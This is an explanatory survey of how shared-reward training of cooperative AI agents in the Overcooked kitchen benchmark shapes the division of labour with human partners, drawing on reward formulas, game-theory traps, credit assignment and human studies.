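# Human roles in teams with AI agents trained on a shared reward

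## Overcooked, shared reward and artificial training partners

Cooperative AI agents are programs that work with a partner towards a common result. Many learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. Many also train only with copies of themselves or with other programs. A person joins such an agent only after training, and what is left for that person to do depends a good deal on what the agent learned to do with its earlier partners.

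*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a person and an agent cooking onion soup in a simulated kitchen. They stand in separate rooms that share two pots, one at the top and one at the bottom. In training, the agent used only the top pot. When the person decides to fill the bottom one, the agent keeps waiting for them to deliver a soup from the top pot. Nobody has told the person that this is their job, and the agent has no way to tell them.

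A newcomer can also face the opposite problem. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) put people in a smaller kitchen with an agent that could do most of the cooking alone.

### The kitchen and its rules

Both kitchens are from Overcooked, a commercial video game in which players run a restaurant kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for research, and it became the usual test of whether an agent can work with an unfamiliar partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that over 700 papers have used it for this purpose.

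The kitchen is a small grid. At each timestep every player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with whatever the player is facing. Interacting with a dispenser gives the player an onion or a plate, and the dispensers never run out. Players and counters can each hold only one item at a time.

To make a soup, the players put three onions into a pot, one at a time, and the soup cooks for 20 timesteps. A player then fetches a plate, puts the soup on it and carries it to the serving area. The delivery earns both players 20 points, and they start on the next soup. In the original experiments, a game lasted 400 timesteps. A team score of 120 therefore means that the team delivered six soups, but it doesn't show who cooked them.

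One soup takes nine interactions, not counting walking. Six are for picking up the onions and dropping them in the pot, and the other three are for fetching the plate, lifting out the soup and serving it. One player can do all nine, or two can split them as they like. Passing an item across a counter adds two interactions, one to put it down and one to pick it up, but may save a long walk.

Some later versions use tomatoes in place of onions, and others offer a choice of soups, so the players also have to agree on which one to cook.

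Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchen layouts, each of which makes a different part of working together difficult. All five are still standard. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of what each layout allows.

| Layout | What the kitchen is like | Can one player make and serve a soup alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One tight room where the players easily block each other | Yes |
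| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms with one player in each. On the left the serving area is close and the ingredients are far from the pots; on the right the reverse holds | Yes, with a long walk |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop. The players must circle in the same direction or they collide | Yes |
| Forced Coordination | Two rooms. The left one has ingredients and plates, the right one has the pots and the serving area | No |
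| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central counter. Players can carry onions all the way round or pass them across | Yes |

The agent that waited at the top pot was in Asymmetric Advantages. McDonald and Gonzalez used Cramped Room.

### One number for the whole team

A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation in the game. Nobody writes the recipe into the policy. The training program runs the game repeatedly, for a billion timesteps per agent in the work of Strouse and colleagues, and after each batch of play it makes the actions that led to more reward slightly more likely.

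Untrained agents rarely make a soup by chance, so researchers usually add small rewards for steps along the way. Carroll and colleagues rewarded agents for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a plate while a soup was cooking and taking a soup out, and they shrank these rewards to zero as training went on. After that, only the shared team reward remained, a single number that every team member received in full, whoever did the work. Game theorists call a game with this kind of reward a common-payoff game.

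In symbols, let π₁ and π₂ be the policies of the two players. Their expected score is

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ¹, aₜ²) ],

where sₜ is the state of the kitchen at timestep t, aₜ¹ and aₜ² are the two players' actions, and E is the average over everything that chance decides. (Many papers also count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.) The reward R takes both players' actions as input and returns a single value. There is no separate R for each player.

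The designer of an agent wants J(π_A, π_H) to be high, where π_A is the agent's policy and π_H is the policy of whichever person it is paired with. But nobody can write down π_H, and real people are far too slow and expensive to take part in a billion timesteps of training. Training therefore needs a substitute for the person, and most methods in this field differ mainly in the substitute they use.

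### Who takes the person's place in training

The simplest method is self-play, in which the agent trains with a copy of itself to maximise J(π, π). This needs no human data, but the agent only has to adapt to its own habits. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two cooks who meet head-on. They can get past each other if one goes left and the other right, or the reverse, and both solutions are equally good. An agent trained by self-play can settle on one solution and never encounter the other. It then has no practice with a person who steps the other way, which is one reason such agents tend to do worse with people than with copies of themselves.

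In population play, training maximises the average of J(π, π_P) over partners π_P drawn from a set P of other artificial agents. In the simplest form, all members of P learn at once, in random pairs. Strouse and colleagues point out that a common payoff encourages agents that learn together to play the same way, so the population ends up less varied than its size suggests.

Later methods therefore mostly work in two stages. They first produce a varied set of partners and freeze them, so that these partners no longer learn. They then train the final agent against the set, and since the partners cannot change, all of the adjusting falls to the agent. Four of these population methods recur in studies with people, and they differ in how they make the partners:

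- FCP, or fictitious co-play, is the method of Strouse and colleagues. The partners are self-play agents that start from different random settings, together with saved copies of each from the beginning and the middle of its training, which stand for less skilled players.
- MEP, or maximum entropy population-based training, comes from Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Each partner earns a bonus for actions that the population as a whole seldom takes, and the final agent then trains more often with the partners it finds hardest to work with.
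- HSP, or hidden-utility self-play, comes from Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Partners pursue randomly drawn private rewards, which stand for human preferences such as a liking for tomato soup when onion soup is quicker.
- COLE, or cooperative open-ended learning, comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. It blurs the two stages. The population grows by one agent at a time, and each new agent trains partly with itself and partly with existing members, above all those that cooperate badly with the rest.

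In all four methods, the final agent still learns from the game score. The private rewards in HSP and the bonus in MEP shape only its training partners. The methods therefore widen the range of partner behaviour the agent can cope with, without changing what it is rewarded for.

Another approach trains the agent with a human proxy, a model that has learned to copy recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people, about 16 games for each layout, and fitted a model that predicts a player's next action from the state of the kitchen, a technique called behaviour cloning. They split the recordings in half. The model from one half served as a training partner, and the model from the other half stood in for the human when they tested the finished agents. The models were rough copies that sometimes walked into an obstacle repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made a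 stuck model take a random action.

Many of the numbers in this literature come from proxies, which are of limited use for studying roles because they do not learn. After a while, a real person learns to keep out of the way of an agent that always takes the same route, while a proxy continues to play as the recorded players did. Tests with a proxy can show how an agent performs with a partner whose habits are fixed, but not how a person would rearrange their own work around the agent.

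Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner the agent never met in training, without any practice together. Zhang and colleagues note that almost all Overcooked studies test an agent in the same kitchen it trained in, so only the partner is new to it. A human participant may be seeing that kitchen for the first time. The agent's policy also usually stays fixed once it meets the person. Some agents have a memory and can respond to what the partner has done so far in the game, but they learned these responses in training.

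### Roles, and kitchens that need two cooks

Overcooked does not assign roles to players. According to the *Overcooked-AI* page on PyPI, a public code index, they should "split up tasks on the fly". One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues reported: "my partner seemed to chose a role and stick with it". For instance, the partner filled the pot while the participant plated and delivered the soup. The participant thought this was the most efficient way to work.

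In a human-AI team, a member's role consists of the part of the task they do and the choices left to them, such as which pot to use, which job to do next, or whether to swap jobs halfway through.

A contribution share is the fraction of useful task steps that one member does. It is easy to count, but the figure depends heavily on which steps are included. The participant who plated and delivered did three of the nine interactions for each soup, a share of one third. If only deliveries are counted, the same participant's share is 100%.

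No such count measures the second part. In that participant's account, the partner chose first and the person took what remained. In Asymmetric Advantages, the person chose the bottom pot, but the agent's policy had no useful response to that choice. Both people had something to do, but they differed in whether their decisions could change how the team worked.

How small a person's share can become depends on the task. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) defines exactly when cooperation is required in planning problems, where agents must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A problem is k-agent solvable if some group of k of the available agents can reach the goal. Cooperation is required if the problem is solvable but not 1-agent solvable. In one example, delivery trucks cannot leave their own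 cities, so no single truck can finish the job if parcels need moving within several cities. Where one agent is enough, more agents only make the work more efficient, for example by finishing it sooner.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measures how far human and agent rely on each other's actions. In Overcooked, it uses Forced Coordination as the case of required cooperation and Counter Circuit as the case of non-required cooperation.

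In Forced Coordination, the player on the left has onions and plates but no pot, and the player on the right has pots but no ingredients. For every soup, the left player must pass at least three onions and a plate across the counter. An agent that ignored its partner would deliver no soup and earn no reward, so training does not favor that behavior.

An agent can score without the human only in kitchens like Counter Circuit, where one player can fetch the onions, carry them around the loop, cook them, and plate and serve the soup. Each soup earns both players the usual 20 points, even if the human stands still. Passing onions across the counter is faster, but it works only if the human picks them up on the other side.

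The definition considers only whether one player can finish the task alone, not how well the team scores. In Asymmetric Advantages either player can make soup alone, so cooperation is not required under it. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) still includes that layout among those where high performance takes collaboration, because each room is badly placed for half of the work. An agent there can make soup without the person's help, but the team makes fewer soups than it would if they collaborated.

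Required cooperation also protects only the first part of a role. The person on the left in Forced Coordination will hand over at least four items for every soup, whatever agent is on the other side. The agent's behavior determines whether that person has any say in the order and pace or just keeps up with its demand for onions.

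## Why a shared reward is indifferent to who does the work

Forced Coordination guarantees the human some work, since nobody can make soup there alone. The other four standard kitchens give no such guarantee. In those, the human's share depends on what the agent learned, and the agent learned it by raising the team score. A short argument suggests that the score does nothing to protect that share:

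1. Both players receive the same reward, R.
2. R depends only on how many soups the team delivers.
3. Two ways of dividing the work that deliver equally many soups therefore earn the same.
4. So nothing in the objective protects the human's part.

Suppose the pots limit a team to 12 soups per game. In one game the agent delivers 10 soups and the human 2, in another the agent delivers 7 and the human 5, and in a third the agent delivers all 12 while the human watches. Counted in deliveries, the human's contribution share is 17% in the first game, 42% in the second and zero in the third. All three games score 240 points, so training on the shared reward does not favour any of them.

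The team also earns 240 points if the human makes every soup and the agent stands in a corner. R neither penalizes nor rewards effort, so a shared reward is not biased against people as such.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true by definition, even when researchers scale the shared reward differently. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) give each member the average of all the members' individual rewards. Using the average rather than the sum changes the size of the shared reward but not which outcomes rank higher.

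The small bonuses that help an agent early in training can make it matter who does the work, though. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) gives a bonus of 3 points for each onion put in a pot. If both players receive the bonuses, it still makes no difference who placed the onions. But if only the player who placed an onion receives its bonus, the agent earns 29 points from a soup whose pot it filled and 20 from a soup whose pot its partner filled, so it gains by getting to the pot first. Designers often phase these bonuses out, as Carroll and colleagues did, but the agent may keep the habit because the remaining reward gives it no reason to change.

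The reward R depends only on deliveries, but deliveries take time and the game ends, so a division of labour that saves walking leaves time for another soup. Where training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per timestep, a soup that arrives 20 timesteps later also counts for about 18% less. The objective therefore favours divisions of labour that deliver more soups sooner. The agent gains by using the human's help when it speeds the team up, and by working around the human when they are slow.

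A shared reward is therefore strictly indifferent to who does the work only when different ways of dividing it earn equal or nearly equal returns. Such cases seem to be common in Overcooked. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that in its version of the game "many distinct joint plans can achieve similar returns", so small differences in a partner's abilities may lead to very different behaviour.

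When two plans earn the same reward, some other feature of training determines which one the agents learn, and that feature may have nothing to do with teamwork. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case in a pair of language-model agents that solve mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors, the other carries out the steps, and the pair receives a single reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent mostly summarised or copied what the planner had written. The researchers measured each agent's influence on the next step by blocking the model's attention to that agent's words, and found that the second agent's influence had dropped well below the planner's. The score on a standard test set also fell, from 75.0 to 74.4.

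They traced much of this one-sided division of labour to one term in the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each conversation by its number of turns. When two conversations earned the same final reward, the shorter one produced a stronger learning signal, and conversations in which one agent did little were shorter. Removing the term reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Nobody intended to reward this division of labour, but the shared reward did not penalize it.

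The objective therefore protects the human's role only to the extent that the number of soups depends on it.

### Relying on a partner who may not play along

Even when cooperation would deliver more soups, the agent has to choose its routine on the strength of the partners it has met. Take another invented kitchen, this time without a cap of 12. The agent can learn one of two routines:

- In the solo routine it does everything itself and the team delivers 10 soups, whatever the partner does.
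- In the joint routine it passes onions across a counter and leaves the cooking to the partner. The team delivers 6 + 8p soups, where p is the chance that the partner plays its part. That makes 14 soups with a perfectly reliable partner and 6 with one who never joins in.

Relying on the partner gives a higher expected reward only if 6 + 8p > 10, or p > 0.5. The agent then works with a human whose p may be quite different from that of any partner it trained with.

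| Partners in training | What the agent learns | Human it meets | Soups delivered | Soups with the other routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself, p = 1 | Joint routine (14 against 10) | p = 0.3 | 8.4 | 10 |
| A mixed population, average p = 0.4 | Solo routine (10 against 9.2) | p = 0.9 | 10 | 13.2 |

Both agents learned the routine that scored best in training, but both lose soups with these human partners. The self-play agent relies on a human who mostly does something else, and the team loses 1.6 soups. The agent from the mixed population works alone, even though the human would have done their part nine times out of ten. That team loses 3.2 soups, or 64 points, and the human has little to do.

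This mechanism is theoretical. It is somewhat plausible because FCP deliberately trains its final agent with copies saved from the very beginning of training, which can barely play. But experiments are needed to show whether weak training partners actually produce solo habits. A direct test would train two otherwise identical agents, one with weak partners and one with strong partners, then pair both with the same capable people and record which tasks the agent and the person each did.

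*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of scenarios for evaluating agents that learn in groups, comes closest to such a test. In one scenario, the agent works in a kitchen modelled on Asymmetric Advantages with a skilled partner who does the jobs that suit its own side. Another scenario uses the same kitchen with partners from earlier in training, who don't do their part, so to succeed the agent has to realise that it "had better do everything itself". This second scenario tests how an agent responds to a weak partner in the same game, but not whether a history of weak partners leaves an agent working alone beside a strong one.

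The invented example also assumes that the agent plays the same routine with everyone, but an agent with a memory doesn't have to. Suppose half of the training partners have p = 0.8 and the other half never cooperate. The average is still 0.4, so an agent that can't tell them apart uses the solo routine, for 10 soups. An agent that can tell them apart uses the joint routine with the reliable partners, for 12.4 soups, and works alone with the rest, for 10, which averages 11.2. Learning about its partner therefore raises the agent's shared reward, in this case by 1.2 soups a game.

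### Cooperation that learners seldom find

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what each routine would yield. In practice it has to learn this by trying the routines, often with a partner that is also still learning, and early attempts at cooperation mostly fail.

Game theorists call a pair of policies an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. A program that learns alone, improving its policy step by step, has one stopping point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that several programs learning together may have many stopping points, which can yield different rewards. So a kitchen can have a good equilibrium and a mediocre one, and agents that reach the mediocre one will stay there.

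Here is an invented kitchen with that property. Each player can pass items across the counter, work alone, or wait. Each entry is the number of soups the team delivers.

| | Partner passes | Partner works alone | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent passes** | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent works alone** | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| **Agent waits** | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Passing items works best if both players do it, but a player whose partner doesn't pick them up only fills the counter. If the partner picks one of the three options at random, as an untrained partner might, passing brings an average of 5.3 soups and working alone brings 6. So the agent shifts towards working alone, its partner does the same, and passing becomes even less attractive. Once the partner always works alone, an attempt to pass yields 2 soups. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) describes the general form of this trap,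 in which trying the better combination looks even worse after the agents have learned the safe one than it did during random exploration.

The good solution in such a game is a shadowed equilibrium. In the definition given by *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an equilibrium π̂ shadows another equilibrium π̄ if, for at least one player i and one alternative policy πᵢ,

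U(πᵢ, π̄₋ᵢ) < min U(πⱼ, π̂₋ⱼ),

where U is the payoff, the subscripts −i and −j stand for the other players, and the minimum covers every player j and every policy πⱼ that j could switch to alone. In words, a lone departure from the good equilibrium can turn out worse than any lone departure from the mediocre one. In the invented kitchen, a player who stops passing and waits brings the team down from 14 soups to 0. When both work alone, no single change brings the team below 2.

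Researchers call it relative overgeneralisation when learners settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average against an arbitrary partner. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with three actions, A, B and C. The players earn +3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. If the partner chooses A with probability p, choosing A earns 9p − 6 on average and choosing B or C earns −6p. A is therefore the better choice only if p exceeds 2/5. Players who start by choosing at random have p = 1/3, just below this threshold, so they drift away from the best outcome.

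The threshold plays the same role as the 0.5 in the example of the two routines, but no weak partner is needed here. Two equally capable learners can discourage each other from cooperating, and either would then use its solo routine with a human. This can happen even though the reward ranks cooperation highest, rather than being indifferent to it. These games prove that the trap exists, but they are very small and their learners have no memory, so they provide little evidence of how often a real Overcooked kitchen contains one.

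### Lazy agents and the problem of credit

An agent that earns 20 points when a soup reaches the serving area has to work out which actions earned them. The soup took at least nine interactions, some perhaps by the agent's partner. The credit assignment problem is working out how much each action, and each team member, contributed to a result. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), this is difficult in teams because agents acting separately can't determine their own contribution to a joint reward.

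One consequence is the lazy agent problem, named in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017). The paper's example is a two-player soccer team rewarded for each goal. One player happens to become the better scorer. The other player's shots have worse results on average, so it learns to stop shooting. It then gets no more practice and stays weak, while the team keeps earning rewards from the stronger player's goals. "Lazy" is a loose word for this, since the weaker player is avoiding an action that lowered the team's score.

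Sunehag and colleagues also describe the opposite error, which they call spurious reward. An agent that can't see what its teammate is doing may receive reward for the teammate's work and become more likely to repeat whatever it was doing at the time.

Their remedy is to learn a separate value for each agent such that the values add up to the value for the team:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q̃₁(h₁, a₁) + Q̃₂(h₂, a₂).

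Here Q is the total reward the team can expect, hᵢ is what agent i has observed so far, and aᵢ is its action. The reward stays shared, but each agent gets a clearer estimate of what its own actions are worth. Sharing one neural network also helps, because both agents then act alike in the same situation. Self-play in Overcooked already does this, but it doesn't guarantee an even split of the work, because the two copies stand in different places and may learn different jobs.

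Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments*, counted the work each agent did. Four agents carried boxes across a simulated warehouse, and each box needed two carriers. Every agent earned 5 points for each delivery, whether or not it had helped. In one successful episode, one of the four carried almost no boxes. Because only two agents had to cooperate at a time, the team could make deliveries without the other two. The same could happen in a kitchen with three cooks if making soup took two of them.

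The researchers then changed the rule so that an agent received the team's reward only if it was carrying a box when the reward arrived or just before. The four agents now carried roughly equal numbers of boxes, and the team earned more. The comparison of individual workloads comes from single episodes, and to write the rule, the researchers had to know in advance what useful work looks like in this warehouse.

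In all of these studies, the idle member is an artificial agent. Its busy teammate has learned to manage with a partner that contributes nothing, so if a designer replaces the idle agent with a person, the busy agent has no practice in sharing the work.

A shared reward can still train large teams. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to act as a whole organisation, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Every member learns from one collective reward, with no estimate of individual contributions. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

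The designers still had to add incentives that the collective reward lacked. They set a time limit, because an objective that ignores time does not favour parallel work when the result is the same. They also penalised hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed. During training, the division of labour on software tasks became more centralised. Opening plans that split the building work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while plans with one main builder and others who test and review rose from 22% to 49%. The other specialists remained active, and the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%.

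Zarov and colleagues also gave the agents a game outside their training. Hunting a stag brings a large reward if at least six of eight players join in, while hunting a hare brings a smaller but certain one. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training, and the agents' reasoning focused increasingly on the risk of depending on others. This resembles the switch to a solo routine when p looks too low. However, the organisations contained no humans, and one training run can't show that the collective reward caused the change.

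### Paying each cook separately

If a shared reward doesn't depend on who did the work, an obvious remedy is to reward each player for its own deliveries. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) notes that such local rewards, which depend only on an agent's own behaviour, discourage laziness.

Rewarding an agent for its own deliveries may be worse for a human partner than a shared reward that is indifferent to who does the work. In the kitchen with a cap of 12 soups, such an agent earns 200 points when it delivers 10 and 140 when it delivers 7, so it gains by leaving the human with less. Two agents trained this way would race to deliver each finished soup, and both would gain by leaving the other to handle the onions.

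If each player were rewarded only for its own deliveries, jobs that make a delivery possible would earn nothing. In Forced Coordination, the player on the left can't reach the serving area, so it would receive zero points however many onions it passed across. Radke and colleagues analyse this problem in a model with two places, where visiting one gives no reward but makes a reward available at the other. An agent that receives only its own reward gets nothing for the first visit. If a team of n agents shares its rewards equally, the agent receives at least r/n for that visit whenever a teammate collects the reward r at the same time, which makes the enabling job worth learning. But they also find that with sharing, each agent's reward depends less on its own actions in larger teams, and coordination suffers.

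There are schemes in between. The warehouse rule pays everyone who had a hand in a delivery, so it would credit the player who passes onions if the designer counted passing as a contribution. An agent under that rule would gain by having a hand in every soup, though a single onion might be enough. Another scheme, the difference reward, pays an agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without its action:

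Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(c, a₋ᵢ),

where G is the team's score, aᵢ is the agent's action, a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions and c is a neutral action such as standing still. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does. For any given behaviour of the partner, the difference reward therefore ranks the agent's actions exactly as the team score does. It makes credit clearer and can speed up learning, but it reserves no work for the human. To do that, a designer would have to change what the reward counts, for example by adding the human's own goals.

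### Agents that learn what a partner is good at

The best evidence against a pessimistic reading comes from Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained Overcooked agents on a shared reward for soups, with temporary bonuses for early steps and no extra objective for understanding their partners. The agents were recurrent, meaning their neural networks carried a memory from one timestep to the next.

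The partners differed in how quickly they could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. A fast partner had to pause for only one timestep between actions on a job, while a slow one had to pause for up to nine. The agent couldn't observe these speeds directly and had to infer them from play. It also had an unusual extra action that let it set its partner's job at each timestep.

The researchers tested the agents in five layouts with speed combinations that had not occurred in training. Recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered more soups than those trained with only one partner, and more than agents without memory. They also matched jobs to abilities more closely, so a partner spent more of its time on the job it did faster.

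To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The classifier did no better than chance at the start of a game, but its accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 600-timestep game with one that had the opposite strengths. Production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved the new partner to the job that suited it.

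When the researchers trained agents with the same variety of partners but without the extra action that gave them power over the partner's job, the classifier recovered much less about the partner's speeds. It recovered less than it did from agents that had met only one partner in training. An agent that can't act on knowing who is fast at what has little use for that knowledge, so the shared reward gives it little reason to keep track.

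In another experiment, agents could see only their own square and what they were holding, and their partners ranged from competent to almost entirely random. Agents trained with this whole range delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without a memory. Training with weak partners therefore did not make them bad teammates. But these are team totals, so they don't show whether the agents used their good partners or only coped with the bad ones.

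*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) achieves similar flexibility with a different method. Its agent, Albatross, explicitly estimates how rational its partner is and takes different actions in Asymmetric Advantages depending on the estimate.

These results refute the claim that a shared reward trains agents to ignore their partners. An agent with a memory, a varied set of partners and some means of influencing them can learn to give a partner useful work, and the invented example with two kinds of partner shows why this increases the reward. But the reward still doesn't depend on who does the work. The agents gave a partner the job it did fastest because that produced more soups. For the same reason, an agent that was faster at everything might keep both jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues set the agent's own speed at a middling level,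 partly to keep it from "dominating the tasks".

The partners were also all artificial, and they switched jobs whenever the agent chose. A person may have their own view of what to do next, and the standard game has no action that sets a person's job, so an agent can influence a human only indirectly, for instance by leaving a pot unfilled or putting an onion within reach. If people did comply as readily as these partners, they would have plenty of work but no say in which job they did.

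## Agents that expect a partner like those they trained with

In the invented kitchen with two routines, the self-play agent lost soups because it relied on a person who mostly did something else. It is natural to say that this agent expected a partner like itself, but for most of these agents the word is only shorthand. Their programs hold no description of the partner and usually make no explicit prediction of the partner's next move. They hold a policy, which training has fitted to whichever partners were available:

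π_A ∈ arg max_π E_{π_P ∼ P} [ J(π, π_P) ].

As before, P is the set of training partners. A policy that satisfies the formula is a best response to P, meaning that no other policy has a higher average score with those partners. In self-play, P contains only the agent itself. In practice, training only comes close to the maximum average score.

The formula doesn't include a person who joins later, so the agent suits them only as far as they behave like some member of P. If no partner in P ever fills the bottom pot, no training game rewards or penalises what the agent does when someone fills it, and its behaviour then is a by-product of what it learned in other situations. An agent can also ignore a rare partner, such as one in fifty who works from the bottom pot, and still come close to the best average.

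### Mistakes that help and mistakes that hurt

Agents trained by self-play have beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games without playing against people during training. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why this success doesn't carry over to teamwork. In both games, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human does.

In the competitive game, the agent wants a high number and the human wants a low one. The agent goes right, which leads to 3 if the human makes the best move. The human picks the wrong branch, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both want a high number. The agent goes left, which leads to 8 if the human makes the best move. The human again picks the wrong branch, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

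The same holds for equilibria in general. Suppose that the agent's policy π* and its training partner's policy σ* form an equilibrium, and that a human with some other policy σ takes the partner's place. If J is the agent's expected score, then

- in a competitive game where one side's gain is the other's loss, J(π*, σ) ≥ J(π*, σ*) for every σ;
- in a common-payoff game, J(π*, σ) ≤ J(π*, σ*) for every σ.

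In the first case σ* was already the opponent's best attempt to hold the agent's score down, so any change from it leaves the agent no worse off. In the second case σ* was the partner's best attempt to push the score up, so a change can't raise the score and may lower it. Even a human who plays well can lower the score by following a different but equally good plan, like the cook who steps to the other side in a narrow passage.

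One kind of agent in the same work, a planner, explicitly assumed that its partner would act optimally. It computed the best joint plan for both players, carried out the first step of its own half, watched what the partner did and then planned again. Carroll and colleagues describe a situation where this goes wrong. The human is near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. In this kitchen the human is better placed to fill pots and the agent to deliver, so the best plan has the human turn round and fetch an onion. But the human is visibly heading for a plate. Because the planner assumes the human will follow the best plan, it keeps walking towards its own plate, and both players end up doing the same job.

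The planner in effect assigns the human a role. It replans at every step, but each new plan still has the human doing whatever would be best for the team from then on. In tests, it scored far lower with a human proxy than with a copy of itself. Much of the gap seemed to come from its assumption that the partner would move as efficiently as possible.

### Sixty players and three kinds of agent

The main experiment by Carroll and colleagues made this a question about learned agents. They compared three kinds:

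- a self-play agent;
- an agent from population-based training, in which a few agents learn in pairs and the program periodically replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best;
- a proxy-trained agent, which began with self-play and then trained more and more with a human proxy.

The researchers first tested all three with a second human proxy. The self-play and population agents scored well with agents of their own type and much worse with the proxy. To check whether this was only because the proxy played poorly, the researchers trained another agent directly with it, and that agent did far better. So a good part of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test partners.

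The test with people used 60 players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each player played all five kitchens with only one kind of agent. Teams with the proxy-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents' teams in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, gave F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01. In follow-up comparisons, teams with the proxy-trained agent scored higher than those with the self-play agent (p = .01) and those with the population agent (p < .01).

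The researchers also checked how well each agent predicted the human's moves. If an agent's policy suits a partner like itself, its action probabilities can be read as its "expectation" of what the partner will do. The self-play and population agents predicted people's actions poorly, but the human proxies predicted them fairly well.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent waited at the top pot, while the proxy-trained agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually kept to one direction for any given part of the task. When they met a person coming the other way, they kept colliding until the person gave way. The proxy-trained agent could lead or follow. When it carried a plate to a finished soup, it kept to the shorter path even if a human was standing in it. When it carried onions, it tended to adapt to the route the human had chosen.

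Carroll and colleagues call these observations speculative and do not report how often each behaviour occurred. Training with a human-like partner made the agent more accommodating in some places, but in one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages its training went badly, and it learned to leave most of the hard work to the human model.

The higher scores may owe more to variety in training than to the human proxy's likeness to people, because the proxy behaves more erratically than a trained agent and so takes its partner into many more situations. The researchers thought this unlikely, since agents trained in a population should also encounter variety and the planner can handle any situation, yet both did poorly with the proxy. But they conceded that enough variety might recover most of the loss, and suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchen layouts, which might force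 it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Other researchers ran a version of that experiment in 2025.

### A larger population, with weak players in it

Strouse and colleagues report that the population that did so badly in 2019 had only three agents, and they suspect that its variety collapsed. When they trained with 32, even agents from ordinary population play did better with people than agents trained by self-play.

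Their own method, FCP, trains an agent with 32 frozen self-play partners, each saved at three stages of training. They compared it with self-play, ordinary population play and a proxy-trained agent in a study with 114 people recruited online. Every participant played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with a random sequence of partners. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly.

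Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the three alternatives (t = 12.3 against self-play, 8.2 against population play and 7.8 against the proxy-trained agent, each with p < 0.001). Participants also preferred the FCP agent to each of the others, but the evidence for this was weaker (t = 4.9 against self-play, 2.5 against population play and 2.0 against the proxy-trained agent, the last with p = 0.047). In the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts, some comparisons favored an alternative over the FCP agent.

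The study also measured how evenly each player used the pots in the two-pot kitchens. The measure is the difference between the two pots' shares of use, so 0 means equal use and 1 means that the player used only one. People averaged 0.14. The FCP agent averaged 0.11, which corresponds to using one pot 55.5% of the time. All the other agents strongly favoured a single pot. A person who switches to the other pot can therefore expect the FCP agent to join in at least some of the time.

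Training with half-trained and untrained partners was essential for the FCP agent. Without them, its deliveries with a human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 soups per game, and it also did far worse with people. When paired with untrained partners, the normal FCP agent delivered 8.6 soups per game, while the version trained only with skilled partners delivered 1.0.

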